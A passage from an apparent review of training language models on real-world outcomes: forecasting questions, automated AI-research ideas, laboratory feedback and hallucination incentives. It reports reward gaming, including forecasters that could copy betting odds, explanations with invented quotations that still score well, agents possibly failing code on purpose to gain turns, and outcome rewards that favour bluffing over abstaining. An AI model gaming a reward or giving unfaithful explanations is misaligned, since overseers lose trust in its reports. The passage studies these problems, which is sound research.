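All four researchers work for Lightning Rod Labs, a company that sells such data, so supporting evidence from other groups is valuable. Ye and colleagues at Georgia Tech and Amazon trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, on 1,028 Polymarket events. On later events, the outcome it rated most likely came true 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6%, and its probabilities also improved.

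### Who decided what had happened?

Software wrote and labelled the 5,120 training questions, work that people would otherwise have done. A language model presumably wrote them. Sutton's complaint about synthetic data applies to this step, since somebody still has to decide what to ask about. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read news from after the cutoff and answered each question yes or no.

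Turtel and colleagues argue that this second model's mistakes only add noise, because it is never shown the forecasts. They are right that this keeps the forecaster from exploiting the second model, which is an advantage over the reward models in RLHF.

But a judge that never sees the forecasts can still make the same mistake every time. Gemini might treat a lack of news reports as proof that nothing happened, or count an announced merger as a completed one. If an event has a 70% chance of happening and the judge misses one in five of the events that do happen, it will record a yes only 56% of the time, and a proper scoring rule will reward a forecast of 56%. Adding more questions would not correct this bias.

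Random mistakes also do harm, because the model is learning a probability, not just which answer is more likely. If the judge reverses one verdict in ten at random, the best-scoring forecast is 66% for an event with a 70% chance and nearly 11% for an event with a 1% chance.

The 500 generated test questions can't reveal such mistakes, because Gemini settled those too. Metaculus is the better test, since people wrote its questions and the site settles them itself. The Brier score improved more on Metaculus than on the generated questions, so Gemini's verdicts were probably good enough to learn from. However, the trained model's calibration error was higher on Metaculus (0.104) than on the generated questions (0.060). The model may have partly learned patterns specific to Gemini's verdicts, though different topics and a smaller test set could also explain the gap. Turtel and colleagues report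 no human check of Gemini's verdicts, even though auditing a few hundred would have cost little.

They also discarded every question whose outcome Gemini couldn't determine with high confidence. The model therefore wasn't trained on events with disputed or poorly reported outcomes, which may be harder to forecast.

### Leaks from the future

Training on past events avoids the wait for outcomes, but later information can get into the model's inputs. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested a common safeguard in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, Google's option to show only pages from before a given date. They used it to search for evidence on 393 Metaculus questions. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained important later information, and for 41%, at least one page gave away the answer.

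One question from 2021 was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The search returned a 2016 article whose text didn't reveal the answer, but a list of related stories beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023. Another page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A page can also reveal an answer by what it leaves out. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that ran to 2025 mentioned no war, which answered a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

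El Lahib and colleagues tested how much this matters by giving a model different sets of these pages for 93 questions from 2025. Its Brier score was 0.244 without any pages, 0.242 with clean pages, and 0.108 with pages that contained strong leaks or the answer itself. The clean pages barely helped, so nearly all the apparent skill came from the leaks. The same model judged which pages leaked, but its judgments agreed reasonably well with people's on a sample of 134.

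Better filters let through fewer search results that reveal later facts. *OracleProto* (2026) reports an audit of 10,000 search results that had passed its filter, of which 137 (1.37%) still stated a later fact. Human reviewers confirmed all 137 and found no others in a sample of 1,000. If such leaks were spread evenly, a model that read 20 results would still see at least one about 24% of the time.

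The choice of questions can also leak answers. "Will the minister resign before 2030?" can be settled in 2026 only if she has already resigned, so in a set of settled questions of this kind, every answer would be yes. Turtel and colleagues limited their 2025 test set to questions that were originally due to close by the time they built it.

A model may also remember the outcome. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) explains that this can happen even if the question never appeared in the model's training data, because later text reflects what happened. *Future-as-Label* states that every training event was settled after Qwen3-32B's knowledge cutoff. The dates alone cannot confirm this, because Alibaba released the model in April 2025, after all the forecast dates used in training. The original model's lack of skill is some reassurance, since a model that remembered the outcomes should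 have scored better. Ye and colleagues avoided the problem by using only forecast dates after their model's release.

Turtel and colleagues dated articles by their publishers' timestamps and excluded any whose timestamps were missing or unclear. This is safer than a date-filtered search, but a publisher can edit an article without changing its original date, so later information can still leak in. Such leaks inflate test scores, and in training they reward the model for finding that information, which won't help it forecast events that haven't happened yet.

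### Waiting until tomorrow

A developer can rule out most leaks by asking about events whose outcomes nobody can know yet. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this every day. It collects upcoming events from 72 websites and uses rules and templates to turn them into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas on 18 April will be between 84 and 85°F. A language model removes questions that are trivial, unsafe or impossible to settle objectively. About 2,000 typically remain, and the system selects 500 of them to balance the topics.

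At 8:00 p.m., the model being trained searches the web and makes four forecasts for each question. The system stores the searches, reasoning and forecasts. At 8:30 p.m. the next day, it fetches the outcomes using separate programs for the different websites, so no language model has to interpret the news. It then calculates the Brier scores and updates the model.

The system loses data even though the wait is short. Over five days, it discarded an average of 35.65% of the questions because it could not find their outcomes in time. At that rate, 500 questions a day would leave about 320 for training. The losses aren't random. Some of the events had been postponed or cancelled, so a model trained this way has little chance to learn how often events are delayed.

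Han and colleagues trained three small open models, with three to eight billion parameters, for eight days. They tested each day's version on the same 500 new questions. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved as training went on, although the paper shows the gains in graphs and doesn't state their size. The models also got better at multiple-choice questions and numerical predictions, which the training had not included.

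The system didn't block betting and forecasting sites, so a model could earn a good score by finding the current odds and repeating them. That would be a sensible way to forecast, but the forecast would come from human judgement, and the model would have learned from the outcome reward where to find that judgement.

Next-day questions also cover only part of what people want to forecast. If each question took a year to settle, eight rounds of training would take eight years unless the rounds overlapped. Developers can get more training data from slow events by asking the model to forecast each event on several dates before it is settled. Ye and colleagues turned their 1,028 events into 3,965 training tasks this way. Compared with training on one date per event, this lowered the Brier score, which here adds up the errors for every possible answer, from 0.668 to 0.626. The benefit was largest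 for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead.

### How AI compares with human forecasters

Human forecasters are now barely ahead of the best AI systems, if at all. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters from Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI systems in its tournament. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). They had won by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Individually, four of the professionals still beat every AI system.

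In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The institute had last collected superforecasters' forecasts in 2024 and adjusted statistically for the different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing improving AI systems with an old human baseline. Wilson's comparison is stronger on this point because people and AI systems forecast in the same season.

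Neither result shows how much outcome training contributed. The leading system on ForecastBench, from Cassi AI, searches for news and combines forecasts from several models, and newer general-purpose models may forecast better with no special training. Lightning Rod's *ai reaches human superforecaster range* (2026) reports that the company's small model, Foresight-v3, ranked fourth. This is a more direct sign that specialised training can help, but the company did not publish a ForecastBench comparison with the same model before training.

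The 2025 forecaster that Turtel and colleagues trained was less accurate than a betting market. Its Brier score was 0.190, compared with 0.151 for Polymarket's prices at the same moment (lower is better). None of the models that Ye and colleagues tested in 2026 matched the crowd's forecasts either.

### Do better forecasts have better explanations?

As in mathematics, training on outcomes can reinforce bad reasoning when it leads to a correct answer by luck, which is common on yes-or-no questions. In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) warn that a forecasting model can earn rewards without learning to reason properly.

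The 2025 training runs show that rewarding accurate forecasts does not ensure readable explanations. Removing the division from GRPO made extreme forecasts much rarer, but some of the explanations switched to Chinese mid-sentence or broke off into gibberish. To correct this in a larger run, the researchers added penalties for such text and for missing explanations, along with a bonus for explanation quality.

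Ye and colleagues came closer to measuring whether forecasts had better support. They saved the articles that GLM-4.5-Air found before and after training, then had several models forecast from each set without searching. Every model's Brier score was better with the articles found after training, by 0.011 to 0.016. The trained model had therefore learned to find evidence that was more useful, including to other models.

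But most of the total gain of 0.074 remained when both versions of GLM-4.5-Air read the same articles, where the trained one did better by about 0.06. It did better by 0.035 even when neither read any articles, so nearly half of the total gain came from giving more sensible probabilities without any evidence.

A model may also need to gather evidence during training to get better at gathering it. Ye and colleagues tried the training method from *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) on GLM-4.5-Air, with articles chosen in advance. The resulting model used its search and reading tools 8.3 times per forecast, down from 12.4 for the original, and its probabilities were worse on one of the two benchmarks. *Future-as-Label* also supplied the articles in advance, so its gains are weak evidence of whether a model will look for good evidence by itself.

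A model given useful articles can still explain its forecast untruthfully. It could learn that most announced mergers go through, forecast 90%, and support the number with an invented quotation from a regulator. If nine in ten such mergers did go through, it would score very well. *TEMPO* (2026) examines whether a forecaster's reasoning is grounded in the evidence it cites, which is the right kind of check, but none of the three main training experiments compared explanations this way before and after training. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* left out long written forecasts because it was unclear how to grade them.

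## Can experiments teach a model to propose ideas that work?

A developer can score a forecast by waiting for the outcome, but somebody has to carry out a research idea before its results can be scored. AI ideas had rated higher than human ideas as written proposals, but they lost that lead when Si, Hashimoto and Yang paid people to carry the ideas out. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that carries out ideas automatically, then tested whether a model could use the results to propose better ones.

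### From an idea to a measurement

The system works only on AI research, where computers can run the whole experiment. A language model describes an idea in a few sentences and lists the code changes it needs. A model then writes ten versions of the changed code. If a version doesn't fit into the existing program, the system sends the model the error and gives it up to two more tries. The system takes the first version that fits, waits for available GPUs (the chips that train AI models), runs the experiment and returns the measured result.

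The model has two tasks. In the pretraining task, it proposes changes to a program that trains a small, 124-million-parameter language model for 25 minutes on eight GPUs. The reward is 1 divided by the loss, which measures how badly the trained model predicts new text. The original program reaches a loss of 3.255, for a reward of 0.307. In the post-training task, the model proposes changes to a GRPO program that trains a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH problems. The reward is the Qwen model's best accuracy on a separate set of problems, which is 48.0% with the original program.

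Claude 4.5 Sonnet proposed 50 ideas for each task and wrote the code for them. Of these, 90% of the pretraining ideas and 84% of the post-training ideas produced a result. When GPT-5 wrote the code for the same ideas, only 78% and 42% did, so many failures came from the code rather than the idea.

### Searching with the results

The more successful way of using the results was evolutionary search, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model reads the results of earlier ideas and proposes a new batch of 50 or 80. At first, half of the ideas in each batch are variations on ideas that beat the original program, and the other half must differ from anything tried before. The share of variations grows in later batches. Si and colleagues ran this search for ten rounds with three models and compared the best results with the best human entries. Those entries came from a Stanford course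 for the post-training task and a public contest for the pretraining task.

| | Original program | Best from search | Best human entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training: accuracy | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Pretraining: time to reach a loss of 3.28 | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

Feedback clearly helped GPT-5 on the pretraining task, where it did better when it proposed 240 ideas over three rounds and saw results between rounds than when it proposed 240 ideas without seeing any results. But only Claude 4.5 Opus kept improving over the ten rounds, while GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet stopped improving early.

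The win over the students may be partly luck. The researchers used the same problems to pick the winner out of 500 ideas and to score it, which favours lucky ideas, and the margin was only 0.6 points. In the winning idea, Claude 4.5 Sonnet dropped GRPO's limit on how far one update can change a token's probability, then tuned the settings. This may work only in this setup, as the researchers did not test the ideas on larger models or other data.

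### Why training raised the average but not the best

The researchers also used the results as rewards to train Qwen3-30B, an open model, with GRPO. Each group contained 256 ideas for the post-training task or 128 for the pretraining task. Ideas whose code failed earned a reward of zero. Average accuracy on the post-training task rose from 25.3% to 34.3% over 40 rounds, and average reward on the pretraining task rose from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds. The best idea in each round did not clearly improve on either task.

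The averages could have risen this much just because more ideas ran, even if none beat the original program. If every idea that ran had matched the original program's 48.0%, the rise in the average from 25.3% to 34.3% would mean that the share of ideas that ran rose from 53% to 71%. The same calculation for the pretraining task gives a rise from 63% to 80%.

The rewards favoured safe ideas over ambitious ones. The best pretraining idea from the evolutionary search had a loss of 3.141 and would earn a reward of 0.318, 3.6% more than the original program. If the code for such an idea failed 4% of the time, it would earn less on average than a trivial change that always ran. On the post-training task, suppose a safe idea runs 95% of the time and reaches 49%, while an ambitious one runs 40% of the time and reaches 60%. The safe idea earns 47% on average and the ambitious one 24%, so training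 favours the safe one. A researcher who can make many attempts would prefer the ambitious idea, because only the best result matters.

During training, Qwen3-30B shifted toward simple, low-risk ideas. Ideas that followed long reasoning failed to run more often, and the model's reasoning quickly grew shorter, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero's had grown longer. At the start, 51 of the 128 pretraining ideas either swapped one standard way of rescaling numbers inside the network for another or averaged the network's parameters over several points in training. By the end, 119 did. Averaging is a good idea, and the best recipe from the evolutionary search included it, but proposing it a hundred times in one round produces no new knowledge. Yue and colleagues had found a similar loss of range in mathematics.

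Si and colleagues tried three remedies. Showing the model earlier results brought no significant improvement. A bonus for longer output kept the reasoning from getting shorter, but the total reward stopped rising. A penalty for repeating earlier ideas kept the ideas varied, but the rewards were not markedly better. The researchers stopped these runs early, so the remedies may deserve a longer trial. Rewarding the best idea in a group, rather than each idea separately, would fit the goal more closely.

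### Narrowing without training

A model's ideas can narrow even when nobody trains it on the results. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied loops in which Claude Opus 4.7 edits a program, runs it for up to five minutes and keeps the edit if the score improves. The four tasks ranged from pretraining a small model to improving a prompt.

The code edits looked as varied as before, but their purposes became less varied. The researchers used software to group one-sentence descriptions of each edit by meaning. Over 500 rounds, the number of groups in recent use fell by 50% to 70%. On the instruction-following task, the variety fell from the equivalent of about six equally common kinds of edit to about three. Raising the randomness of the model's output hardly helped.

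The researchers also tested the improved programs on benchmarks the model never saw. The table shows the gains after 300 rounds, in percentage points, on the loop's own score and on these unseen benchmarks. Each benchmark gain is calculated by multiplying the reported gain on the loop's score by the reported share that carried over.

| Method | Instruction following | Mathematics | Question answering |
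|---|---|---|---|
| Usual loop | 8.9 → 4.1 | 11.7 → 4.4 | 9.4 → 4.6 |
| Random choice among the model's first suggestions | 4.1 → 3.3 | 5.6 → 4.1 | 5.0 → 4.0 |
| Loop with measures against narrowing | 8.8 → 7.0 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 9.3 → 7.6 |

The usual loop gained about twice as much as random choice on its own score, but only slightly more on the separate benchmarks. Most of the extra gain from adapting to the results was therefore limited to the score the model was adapting to. The last row shows that much of this shortfall was avoidable, although some is natural because the benchmarks measure somewhat different skills. For example, the mathematics loop used primary-school word problems, while its separate benchmarks were science questions and competition mathematics.

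The system in that row favoured rare kinds of edit and rejected any edit whose description closely resembled one of the last 200 it had accepted. Every ten rounds, it also checked the program on separate data and went back to an earlier version if the two scores had drifted too far apart. On further benchmarks that no part of the system had used, 74% of the gain carried over on average, compared with 41% for the usual loop. Without the check on separate data, the share was still 67%, so most of the improvement over the usual loop came from keeping the ideas varied.

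### Keeping whatever frees disk space

Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026), in *Survival is the Only Reward*, propose dropping the score and keeping whatever behaviour has a lasting useful effect on its environment. They tested this with Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a small language model, in a simulated network of Linux computers. The prompt told the model to free up disk space for future backups. The model explored the network, listed strategies, and wrote and ran code. If an attempt increased the available space, everything the model wrote during that attempt could become training data. Each new version trained on this data and 500 older examples from a question-and-answer site, which were included to keep the model from forgetting other skills.

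The researchers ran three lines of 13 versions each. All three followed the same procedure for the first five versions. After that, one line kept training on all the data so far, one used only data from its latest three versions, and one used data from its three most successful versions. The table shows the average space freed per run, in gigabytes, over three tests of each version.

| Training data after version 5 | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 11 | Version 13 |
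|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 5.2 | 18.1 | 21.4 | 25.6 |
| Latest three | 5.7 | 4.8 | 14.0 | 14.9 |
| Best three | 7.3 | 7.7 | 17.5 | 9.5 |

All three lines improved, so the method can work without human labels on the new data. Dodgson and colleagues attribute the third line's late collapse to training on peak performances, which they think preserved strategies that succeeded individually but didn't fit together. The evidence is thin because they tested each procedure on only one line. Version 2 freed 18.1 gigabytes in one line and 4.8 in another, although both had followed the same procedure until then, so chance made a large difference.

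The models' learning was also narrow. They dropped or merged far more strategies than they added. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the original model solved 77.6% on the first attempt, and the final versions solved 74.1% to 75.6%.

In two of the lines, code from the later versions never worked on the first attempt. Dodgson and colleagues believe the models failed deliberately to get extra turns for exploring. But when an attempt succeeded after some debugging, the training data included both the failed and the corrected code, with equal credit for each. The models may have learned to imitate the whole sequence, which would be a simpler explanation.

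Disk space is a proxy that people chose, and it was the goal given in the prompt. A program that deleted someone's only copy of a thesis would count as a success, which weakens the paper's argument that this kind of selection makes it impossible to exploit a proxy.

### Reading results from a laboratory

AI systems that propose ideas rarely get feedback from physical experiments. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, found nine closed-loop systems, which use the results of testing their ideas to guide the next ones. In seven of them, the feedback came from a mechanical or executable check. Physical experiments had validated only one, a materials system that predates large language models.

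In the largest recent case, a general-purpose model read the laboratory's results but did not train on them. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues used GPT-5 to improve cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of DNA, chemicals and the contents of broken-open cells. GPT-5 designed the mixtures, and robots at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks made four copies of each and measured how much of a fluorescent protein they produced. GPT-5 then used the results to design the next round. Six rounds over six months tested 29,527 different mixtures. The cost per gram of protein fell from $698, the best earlier published result, to $422, and the yield per litre rose by 27%.

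It is hard to tell how much of this came from GPT-5 learning from the results. Halfway through, people improved the lysate and changed the DNA. They also gave GPT-5 internet access, analysis software and the paper describing the earlier record. The researchers don't report a comparison in which GPT-5 designed later rounds without seeing the earlier results.

The costs suggest that people made an important contribution. The earlier record works out at $1,676 per litre of mixture and the new one at about $1,283, a saving of $393. Lysate and DNA made up more than 90% of the earlier cost, so even free chemicals would have saved less than $168. At least $225 of the saving must have come from using less lysate and DNA, and the laboratory's standard procedure fixed the amounts of both. GPT-5 found chemicals that gave a high yield with those smaller amounts, though the improved lysate probably helped.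 OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the result covers one protein in one system and that the work required human oversight.

The project also provides a small test of whether a language model can judge ideas in advance. In the first three rounds, another language model played the role of a senior scientist and scored the designs before the robots ran them. Some of the best mixtures came from designs it had given low scores.

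In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (Cutts, Coller and colleagues, 2026), AI agents designed aptamers, which are short strands of DNA that fold up and bind to a particular protein. The agents designed about 1,000 strands in each of three rounds, for two target proteins. The table shows the share of new designs that bound to their target.

| Target | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
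|---|---|---|---|
| Thrombin | 0 of 167 (0%) | 54 of 208 (26.0%) | 131 of 311 (42.1%) |
| Myoglobin | 20 of 196 (10.2%) | 9 of 244 (3.7%) | 184 of 549 (33.5%) |

The hit rate for myoglobin dipped in the second round. The agents had kept using a DNA shape called a G-quadruplex, but most of the strands that bound to myoglobin also stuck to other proteins. The agents found this cause in the data and moved 72% of the next round's myoglobin designs to other shapes, and the hit rate recovered. They could do this only because the laboratory had also tested the strands on other proteins and on bare magnetic beads of the kind used to hold the targets. Without those tests, strands that stick to many things would have counted as hits.

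No random DNA sequence counted as a hit in any round, so the hits were unlikely to be measurement errors. But this control doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because the researchers also replaced the first round's general system with a more specialised one. The strongest thrombin binders they tested individually were modified versions of published aptamers, while the entirely new designs bound weakly.

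Feedback loops with far fewer samples can work when the question is simple. In *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (Takahara, Nishio and colleagues, 2026), agents ran 18 experiments on growing thin films of lithium cobalt oxide and found that the films grew best between 650 and 690°C. A single campaign can't show whether an ordinary optimisation program would have found this range as quickly.

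Materials research also shows that a laboratory result may need interpretation before anyone can use it as a reward. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, became known for making 43 new materials. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) points out that this discovery is no longer considered settled after a correction in *Nature*. The robots had made real samples, but researchers still had to identify what was in them.

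### Does the feedback itself help?

*Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) ran language models on CRISPR screens, experiments that switch off many genes to find the ones that matter, and varied only whether the models saw the results of earlier rounds. Models from several families found more of the genes that matter when they saw the results, and a system trained specifically to adapt to results did better still. An earlier study by Gupta and colleagues found that agents were largely insensitive to such feedback. The findings may differ because the models differed in capability.

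*Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (Zeng and Luo, 2026) reports less encouraging results. The study replayed 36 recorded protein experiments, starting with 96 measurements and revealing 96 more in each of six rounds. A language model adjusted a program that predicts protein properties and chose what to measure next. When it controlled both, it did no better than random adjustments (the difference in prediction quality was −0.008, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.034 to +0.018). Giving it feedback repeatedly was not detectably better than using a single recommendation it made at the start. When the measurements were chosen at random, the language model's adjustments did beat making none. Its existing knowledge was therefore useful, but there was no sign that it learned much from a few hundred measurements.

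### Training on laboratory measurements

Researchers have also used laboratory measurements to update models' weights, mostly in specialised protein models. *Aligning protein-generative models to experimental fitness with ProteinDPO* adapts direct preference optimisation, a method that trains language models on pairs of answers ranked by people. Measured stability replaces human preference, so the model learns to favour the more stable protein sequence in each pair. The review *Steering generative models for protein design* describes a similar project that used reinforcement learning to steer a model towards brighter versions of a fluorescent protein.

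*Efficient, Few-shot Directed Evolution with Energy Rank Alignment* describes a loop in which a model proposes protein sequences, trains on pairs of them ranked by measured results, and then proposes more. On five datasets of protein measurements, training made the model more likely to propose highly active sequences.

Ranking results in pairs yields many comparisons from a small batch. A plate of 96 measured proteins gives 4,560 pairs, though they all share the same 96 measurement errors. Training on such pairs gives the clearest cases of grounded feedback replacing human ratings, because the training method was designed for people's preferences and the rankings come from the laboratory instead.

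### Can a predictor replace the laboratory?

A program that predicted experimental results accurately would remove most of the cost. Cutts and colleagues tested this idea by comparing 12 computed scores with the laboratory results for 1,441 strands from the third myoglobin round. They measured how often each score ranked a strand that bound above one that didn't. Guessing would give 50%. Boltz-2, a program that predicts how molecules fit together, got 49.9%, and most of the other scores were also close to 50% or below it. The best score reached 76%, but it measured only how cleanly the DNA folds and didn't involve the target protein.

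Using Boltz-2's scores as the reward would have trained an agent to propose strands that don't work. None of the 25 designs with the highest Boltz-2 confidence scores was a hit. With an overall hit rate of 20%, this would happen by chance about one time in 300.

Predictors are more useful for proteins, for which there is more data. *Self Distillation Fine-Tuning of Protein Language Models Improves Versatility in Protein Design* (2025) trained a protein model on those of its own outputs that passed a set of computational filters. This improved the stability, function and novelty of its designs without any laboratory work, but a model trained this way also inherits the filters' biases. The paper also suggests using stricter filters to choose which proteins to test in the laboratory, which is safer because a measurement then determines whether each tested design works.

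### How many rewards can a laboratory supply?

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik et al., 2026) describes feedback from biomedical experiments as sparse, delayed and noisy, unlike checks in mathematics, which require almost no resources.

The table compares four sources of rewards. Two of them, the program and the small laboratory, are invented examples. The program takes a minute to run on each of 100 computers. The laboratory runs a week-long test on one 96-well plate, using four wells per design. The last column shows how long each source would take to complete 68 rounds, the number Qwen3-30B needed on the pretraining task.

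| Source | Rewards per round | Length of a round | Rewards per day | 68 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short program | 100 | 1 minute | 144,000 | 68 minutes |
| Pretraining ideas on 1,024 GPUs | 128 | 25 minutes | 7,400 | 28 hours |
| Aptamer laboratory | 1,000 | 10 days | 100 | 1.9 years |
| Small laboratory | 24 | 7 days | 3.4 | 1.3 years |

Time can be a bigger obstacle than money. Each aptamer costs about $3 to test, so the 8,704 rewards in the pretraining run would cost about $26,000. But reinforcement learning needs the results of one round before it can start the next, and testing more aptamers at once doesn't shorten the ten-day wait. This helps explain why most laboratory systems have a model read the results. The model can combine a few dozen measurements with its existing knowledge of chemistry, while GRPO learns only from the rewards.

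Noise reduces the value of each reward further. In the cell-free experiments, copies of the same mixture typically varied by 17%, even after the researchers had improved the equipment's precision. Suppose one mixture really produces 10% more protein than another. If the laboratory measures each once, the worse mixture will appear better about 34% of the time. Measuring each four times lowers this error rate to about 20%, and measuring each 16 times lowers it to just under 5%.

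Picking the best of many designs makes the problem worse. If the small laboratory tested 24 equally good designs four times each, the apparent winner would look about 17% better than average by luck alone. GRPO would add to the error, because dividing by the standard deviation scales pure noise up to the size of a real difference. Retesting the best designs, as Smith and colleagues did with their mixtures, is the right protection, but it uses up testing capacity. With 16 wells per design, the small laboratory could test only six designs a week and would need almost 11 weeks to fill a single GRPO group of 64.

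## Does rewarding correct outcomes stop a model from bluffing?

When an outcome reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer, while a guess has some chance of scoring higher. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is a main reason models keep hallucinating, or producing plausible falsehoods. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

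A random date is right about once in 365 times, so guessing earns an average reward of 0.003, while abstaining earns 0. Suppose GRPO scores a group of eight answers: one lucky guess, four wrong dates and three "I don't know"s. The lucky guess gets an advantage of +2.65, and each of the other seven answers gets −0.38. Training therefore discourages "I don't know" as much as a wrong date.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a wrong answer costs λ points and "I don't know" earns 0, an answer with a probability p of being right earns on average:

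Expected score = p − (1 − p)λ

This is above zero only when p is greater than λ / (1 + λ). A developer who wants answers only when the model is more than t confident should therefore set the penalty at t / (1 − t), which is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%.

Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to penalize wrong answers in this way and to state the confidence threshold in the instructions, so that a model can adjust its caution to the question. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining, so training a model to do well on those nine trains it to guess.

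### Problems without an answer

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how outcome training affects how often models abstain. They trained four models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. They then tested the models on questions that have no answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of one set of these questions before training and 8% afterwards. In some cases refusal rates fell by more than 80%, a drop the researchers call the hallucination tax.

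Some of the test problems were competition problems with necessary information removed. In one original problem, somebody writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, starting with 1, and erases one of them. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, so the erased number must be 7. If the problem doesn't say that the numbers start with 1, they could also run from 27 to 44, which would make the erased number 37. A model with ordinary outcome training assumed without justification that there were 18 numbers, and answered 37.

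The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward. Each cell of the table shows the result of ordinary training, followed by the result with the unanswerable problems.

| Model | Refusals, unanswerable maths | Refusals, unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy, MATH-500 | Accuracy, AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 70% → 70% | 55% → 47% |
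| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 72% → 72% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 43% → 40% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 70% → 70% | 57% → 47% |

Three of the models recovered, but their scores fell modestly on most mathematics tests and more on the AMC, a set of 40 competition problems. The smallest model barely changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training data.

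The near-perfect refusal rate on factual questions is harder to interpret, because all the answerable questions in the evaluation were about mathematics. A model that had started refusing every factual question would have got the same score. The training also taught the models to notice missing information, which is different from recognising their own limits. Responding "I don't know" to an answerable problem still earned 0, so guessing remained the best policy when a problem was too hard for the model.

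The remedy also relied on judgement. OpenAI's o3-mini removed or changed information to make the problems unanswerable, and no outcome confirmed that this worked. Two of the researchers checked 300 of its problems by hand and judged 87% unanswerable. On the rest, the reward could penalize a model for solving the problem.

### Right answers from unsound reasoning

Outcome training can also make a model less truthful on questions that do have answers. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) compared models with and without extensive training in reasoning. On the question sets TruthfulQA and HalluQA, another language model judges whether each answer is truthful. On HaluEval, the model being tested chooses which of two answers is correct. The table shows the percentage of truthful or correct answers, with the reasoning model second in each pair.

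| Pair | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 53.0 → 45.2 | 70.6 → 51.8 | 59.1 → 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 36.7 → 6.9 | 38.4 → 11.6 | 32.0 → 3.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.4 → 8.8 | 36.7 → 14.6 | 12.2 → 4.6 |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 59.0 → 62.4 | 62.6 → 70.2 | 53.1 → 56.0 |

The biggest drops are weak evidence against outcome rewards, because the two distilled models were trained to imitate R1's written reasoning and were not themselves trained with rewards. Their HaluEval scores are also far below the 50% that random guessing would score, so missing knowledge is probably not the only problem, and the format of their answers is perhaps another. The DeepSeek pair is more informative. OpenAI's o1 did better than GPT-4o on all three tests, so reasoning training does not have to make a model less truthful.

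Li and Ng read 200 cases that V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not, and traced most of the errors to a false step in R1's reasoning. Rewarding the final answer can reinforce false steps when the answer happens to be right, as it can with lucky guesses in mathematics. If a question asks which of two film directors was born first, a model can invent both birth dates and still name the right director half the time.

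Their remedy is to score each sentence of the reasoning. A separate model compares the sentence with passages from Wikipedia and gives it +1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither. The method adds the average of these scores to the reward for the answer, then adjusts the credit within each answer. If an answer has an advantage of +1.73 but one of its sentences contradicts the evidence, the tokens in that sentence get −1.73 instead. Likewise, a supported sentence in an answer with a negative advantage gets positive credit.

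Li and Ng trained Qwen2.5-7B with this method on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 mathematics problems, using the ordinary answer reward for the mathematics. The model's score rose from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA and from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 35.7% to 75.5%. It also did better than the same model trained with answer rewards alone. But the method needs a reliable passage for every question, so the reward again depends on human-written reference material.

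### A verdict that no test can confirm

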